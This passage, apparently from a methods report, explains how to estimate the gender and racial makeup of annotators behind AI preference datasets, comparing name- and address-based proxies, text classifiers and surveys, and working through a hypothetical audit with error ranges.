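| Black | 65% | 74% | 23.4% | 20.5% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 74% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Asian | 57% | 67% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Other | 13% | 20% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The method missed more than a third of Black voters, but a reader might assume that it found 74% of them, because Xin and colleagues call the third column "accuracy". The method also labelled 140,072 Black voters as White and only 82,036 White voters as Black, though they describe these errors as comparatively balanced. Errors involving the other groups offset a little of that difference of about 58,000, leaving a total undercount of about 54,000 Black voters.

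Part of the problem comes from converting probabilities to labels, and averaging the probabilities avoids that step. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) compared the two approaches on Florida's voter file. Labels overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaged probabilities understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8. Across all five racial categories, the average error was 2.3 points with labels and 1.0 with averaged probabilities.

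Averaging cannot correct probabilities that are wrong to begin with. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, studied a commercial voter file that campaigns and academics use widely. In North Carolina, the file labeled 28.2% fewer voters as Black than had identified themselves as Black. Badly calibrated probabilities caused 16.3 points of that shortfall, and turning them into labels caused the other 11.9. Keeping only the confident guesses, such as those above 80%, which an auditor may also be tempted to do, made the bias worse and left many people without a label.

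### Bias when comparing groups

An auditor may also want to know whether women and men in a dataset chose differently. Wrong labels distort this comparison because they mix the two groups. Chasalow and colleagues show that, for two groups, if the errors are unrelated to the outcome within each true group, the measured gap shrinks by a fraction equal to the sum of the two labels' error rates. In the donated ChatGPT histories, 24% of the people labelled women were men, and 21% of those labelled men were women. With labels like these, a true ten-point difference between women's and men's choices would appear as about 5.5 points.

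In practice, the errors are often related to the outcome, and the bias can then be in either direction. Both comparisons come from North Carolina.

| Difference between Black and White voters | From self-reported race | From the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Registered as Democrats (McCartan and colleagues) | 54.6 points | 24.1 points |
| Average monthly car insurance premium (Xin and colleagues) | $2.66 | $3.42 |

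The estimate for party registration missed more than half of the gap, even though it used probabilities rather than labels. Among people with the same surname and address, Black voters are more likely than White voters to be Democrats, and a proxy built from surnames and addresses cannot detect that difference. McCartan and colleagues recovered most of the gap, estimating it at 48.5 points, by assuming that surnames are unrelated to party among people of the same race in the same place.

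The insurance premiums were average quotes for a standard driver of the voter's age and gender in their ZIP code, so they depended heavily on address. The proxy also used addresses, and it was more likely to label white people as Black if they lived in areas with many Black residents. If premiums in those areas were high, these errors would exaggerate the gap. Xin and colleagues estimate that mislabelling alone, without this link between errors and premiums, would have reduced the gap to $1.71. The proxy still overstated the gap after they controlled for age, gender and each area's income, poverty and unemployment.

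A similar problem could arise in preference data if a classifier guesses gender partly from topic. Suppose it labels people who ask about code as men, and everyone prefers longer answers to coding questions. The people labelled as men will then appear to prefer longer answers, even if women and men have the same preferences.

### Gender inferred from names

Researchers who study authorship often use software that guesses gender from first names. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed scholars who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals. They compared 19,924 people's self-reports with the output of four tools for gender and four for race and ethnicity.

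Error rates varied widely between groups. *What's in a Name?*, a summary of the study, reports that the tools misgendered Chinese women 43% of the time, which is not much better than random guessing. One likely reason is that Chinese names lose information about gender when written in the Latin alphabet. The race tools misclassified Black people from highly educated families 80% of the time. Crowdworkers tend to be better educated than the general public, so error rates measured on the general public may be too optimistic for Black annotators.

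An auditor correcting a count of women would need separate error rates for Chinese women, and would therefore also need some idea of how many annotators were Chinese.

### Why preference data rarely allow these methods

Public preference datasets usually replace annotators' names with random IDs and leave out their addresses. The vendor has the names, so it could run these tools, but it could also just ask its workers.

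Another obstacle is that the US publishes racial breakdowns only for surnames with at least 100 holders, and few other countries publish anything similar. Chasalow and colleagues replace the breakdowns with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. The method also worked on Lebanon's voter register, where the groups were religious sects, so it might one day help a vendor with workers in many countries. However, the language model's list of Asian surnames included Lee, and most Florida voters called Lee are White or Black, so the method also has to account for how many members of each group live in an area.

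Crowdworkers may also differ from their neighbours. McCartan and colleagues advise analysts who study only part of a country's population to use that group's own racial mix in the formula, if they know it. An auditor can't do this, because the annotators' racial mix is what the auditor is trying to estimate.

Clicks and short prompts give an auditor much less information than a surname and an address, so most proxies for annotators will probably produce larger errors than those in the voter studies.

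### Asking the annotators

CDT (2024), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology to measuring demographics, lists asking people directly alongside observing or inferring their traits. For annotators whom the auditor can still reach, asking is hard to beat. If 400 randomly chosen annotators all answer, the 95% margin for a group's share is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 4.9 percentage points

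The margin is smaller if 400 people are a large part of the workforce. In a dataset with 1,000 annotators, it would be about four points. The calculation needs no error rates from another dataset. A three-minute survey of 400 people would cost £240 before platform fees, at the £12 an hour that *PRISM-X* paid its participants.

Some people will not answer, and those who do may be different. The resulting error is

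(1 − response rate) × (respondents' share − non-respondents' share)

In the table, half of the 400 respondents are women. The error and range are in addition to the five-point sampling margin.

| Response rate | Error if 40% of non-respondents were women | Possible share of women if nothing is known about non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 points | 40–60% |
| 60% | 4 points | 30–70% |
| 40% | 6 points | 20–80% |
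| 20% | 8 points | 10–90% |

Inviting more people does not reduce this error unless a larger proportion of them answer. Sending reminders to 500 people is usually better than sending a single message to 2,000.

*PRISM-X* gives a rough idea of how returning annotators can differ from the original group. About two years after PRISM, 530 of its 1,500 participants took part in a new experiment. Of those who returned, 8.9% were born in South Africa, compared with 6.1% of the original group, and 14.9% were aged 18 to 24, compared with 19.8%. Both differences are larger than chance would normally produce, though ageing may explain part of the second. The share of women was 50.0%, compared with 47.9% originally, a difference that could easily be chance. A survey of the returning participants would have estimated the original gender split fairly accurately but understated the share of young adults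 by about five points.

Volunteers who respond to an open announcement are a weaker basis for an estimate than a random sample. OpenAssistant's creators posted a survey on the project's Discord server and received 270 answers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* states that 89.1% of "the annotators" identify as male. The paper acknowledges that the survey favoured people active on Discord at the time, and that active contributors were more likely to respond. A random sample of 270 would have had a margin of error of about four percentage points, but that margin does not apply to people who selected themselves. An accurate wording would have been "89.1% of the contributors who answered a survey on Discord identified as male".

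### Correcting a proxy with a small survey

A survey too small to be precise by itself can still correct a proxy. The auditor applies the proxy to all the annotators, asks a random sample of them for the trait and calculates

corrected share = proxy's share among all annotators + (self-reported share − proxy's share) among respondents

This is the difference estimator from survey statistics. It does not rely on error rates from another dataset, because the survey measures the proxy's error on the same workforce.

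A more accurate proxy reduces the survey's margin of error more. Suppose 34% of a large workforce are women and 200 randomly chosen annotators answer the survey. The survey alone has a margin of 6.6 points. Adding a classifier as accurate as the one in the donated histories, with 50% recall for women and an 8% false-positive rate, reduces the margin only to 6.3 points. A classifier with 95% recall and a 3% false-positive rate would reduce it to 2.7 points, the same as surveying six times as many people.

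An improvement of 0.3 points does not justify running a classifier of the first kind on everyone's messages, especially given the risks to privacy. The auditor could instead use the 200 answers to estimate the classifier's recall and apply the usual correction formula. But only about 68 of the respondents would be women, so the recall estimate would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

A proxy can also reveal some non-response bias. If a classifier labels 35% of respondents as women but only 24% of all annotators, women were probably more likely to respond. The formula corrects for this difference, but its estimate is still biased if respondents are easier or harder to classify than non-respondents.

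### A worked audit

Suppose an American company has published a preference dataset of 60,000 comparisons by 1,200 annotators. The annotators wrote their own prompts, and each annotator has an ID. The company will recruit more women if fewer than 25% of the annotators were women, so an auditor tries to estimate that share.

The vendor reports that 52% of its workers are women. The auditor does not know how the vendor chose workers for this project, so the estimate allows for women being anywhere from half as likely to twice as likely as men to take part. Under that assumption, between 35% and 68% of the annotators were women.

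A text classifier labels 288 of the 1,200 annotators (24%) as women. In hide-and-recover tests on three documented datasets, its recall for women ranged from 40% to 60%, and its false-positive rate from 5% to 10%. With recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 8%, the corrected share is 38%. The auditor then repeats the correction using the extremes of both ranges, which gives shares from 28% to 54%. Allowing for chance errors in the labels widens the range to 24–61%. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) proposes this approach for audits of medical software, calculating disparities under a range of assumed errors in guesses about patients' race.

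The auditor also tries to estimate the share of women from the annotators' choices. Women and men chose so similarly in the reference data that the estimate's interval runs from 0% to 100%. The auditor reports this result too, because leaving it out would make the evidence look more consistent than it is.

One of the two usable methods gives a range centred on 52%, and the other gives one centred on 38%. The auditor reports the full span of both ranges, 24–68%. Their overlap, 35–61%, would be right only if both sets of assumptions held. Averaging the two centres to get 45% would be a mistake, because nothing suggests that the methods' errors cancel. The full span extends just below 25%, so the company still cannot decide.

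The auditor then asks the vendor to forward a short survey to 300 randomly chosen annotators. Half of them answer and agree to let the auditor link their answers to their IDs. Of these 150 respondents, 66 (44%) are women, but the classifier had labelled only 39 of the 150 (26%) as women. The corrected share is 24 + (44 − 26), or 42%, with a margin of seven points. If the share of women among non-respondents differed from the share among respondents by up to ten points, the estimate could move by up to another five points either way.

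| Evidence | What the auditor varied | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's pool | Women half to twice as likely as men to take part | 35–68% |
| Text classifier | Recall of 40–60%, false positives of 5–10% | 24–61% |
| Choices | Nothing, because the result was already uninformative | 0–100% |
| Survey corrected with the classifier | Non-respondents up to ten points different | 30–54% |

The survey range is the main result because its assumptions are the easiest to defend. It also answers the company's question. The true share of women could be as low as 25% only if sampling error were at its limit and the share among non-respondents were 20 points lower than among respondents.

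Those figures are for annotators rather than judgements. In the survey, women had made an average of 40 comparisons each and men 58, so women made only about 35% of the respondents' judgements. The auditor reports this share separately and warns that a few people who made many comparisons could change it.

The published report should also include:

- the wording of the survey question and the answers it allowed
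- the number of people invited and the number who answered
- the dates of the dataset, the pool figures and the survey
- every method the auditor tried, including those that failed
- the results of the hide-and-recover tests for women and men separately
- the assumption behind each range, and how far it would have to be wrong to change the decision.

The main finding could then read: "We estimate that 30–54% of the 1,200 annotators were women, assuming that the share among annotators who did not answer our survey was within ten percentage points of the share among those who did."

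The evidence would not support this version: "Women were under-represented, at 42% of annotators compared with 51% of American adults." The range includes 51%, so the annotators may have matched the population on gender.
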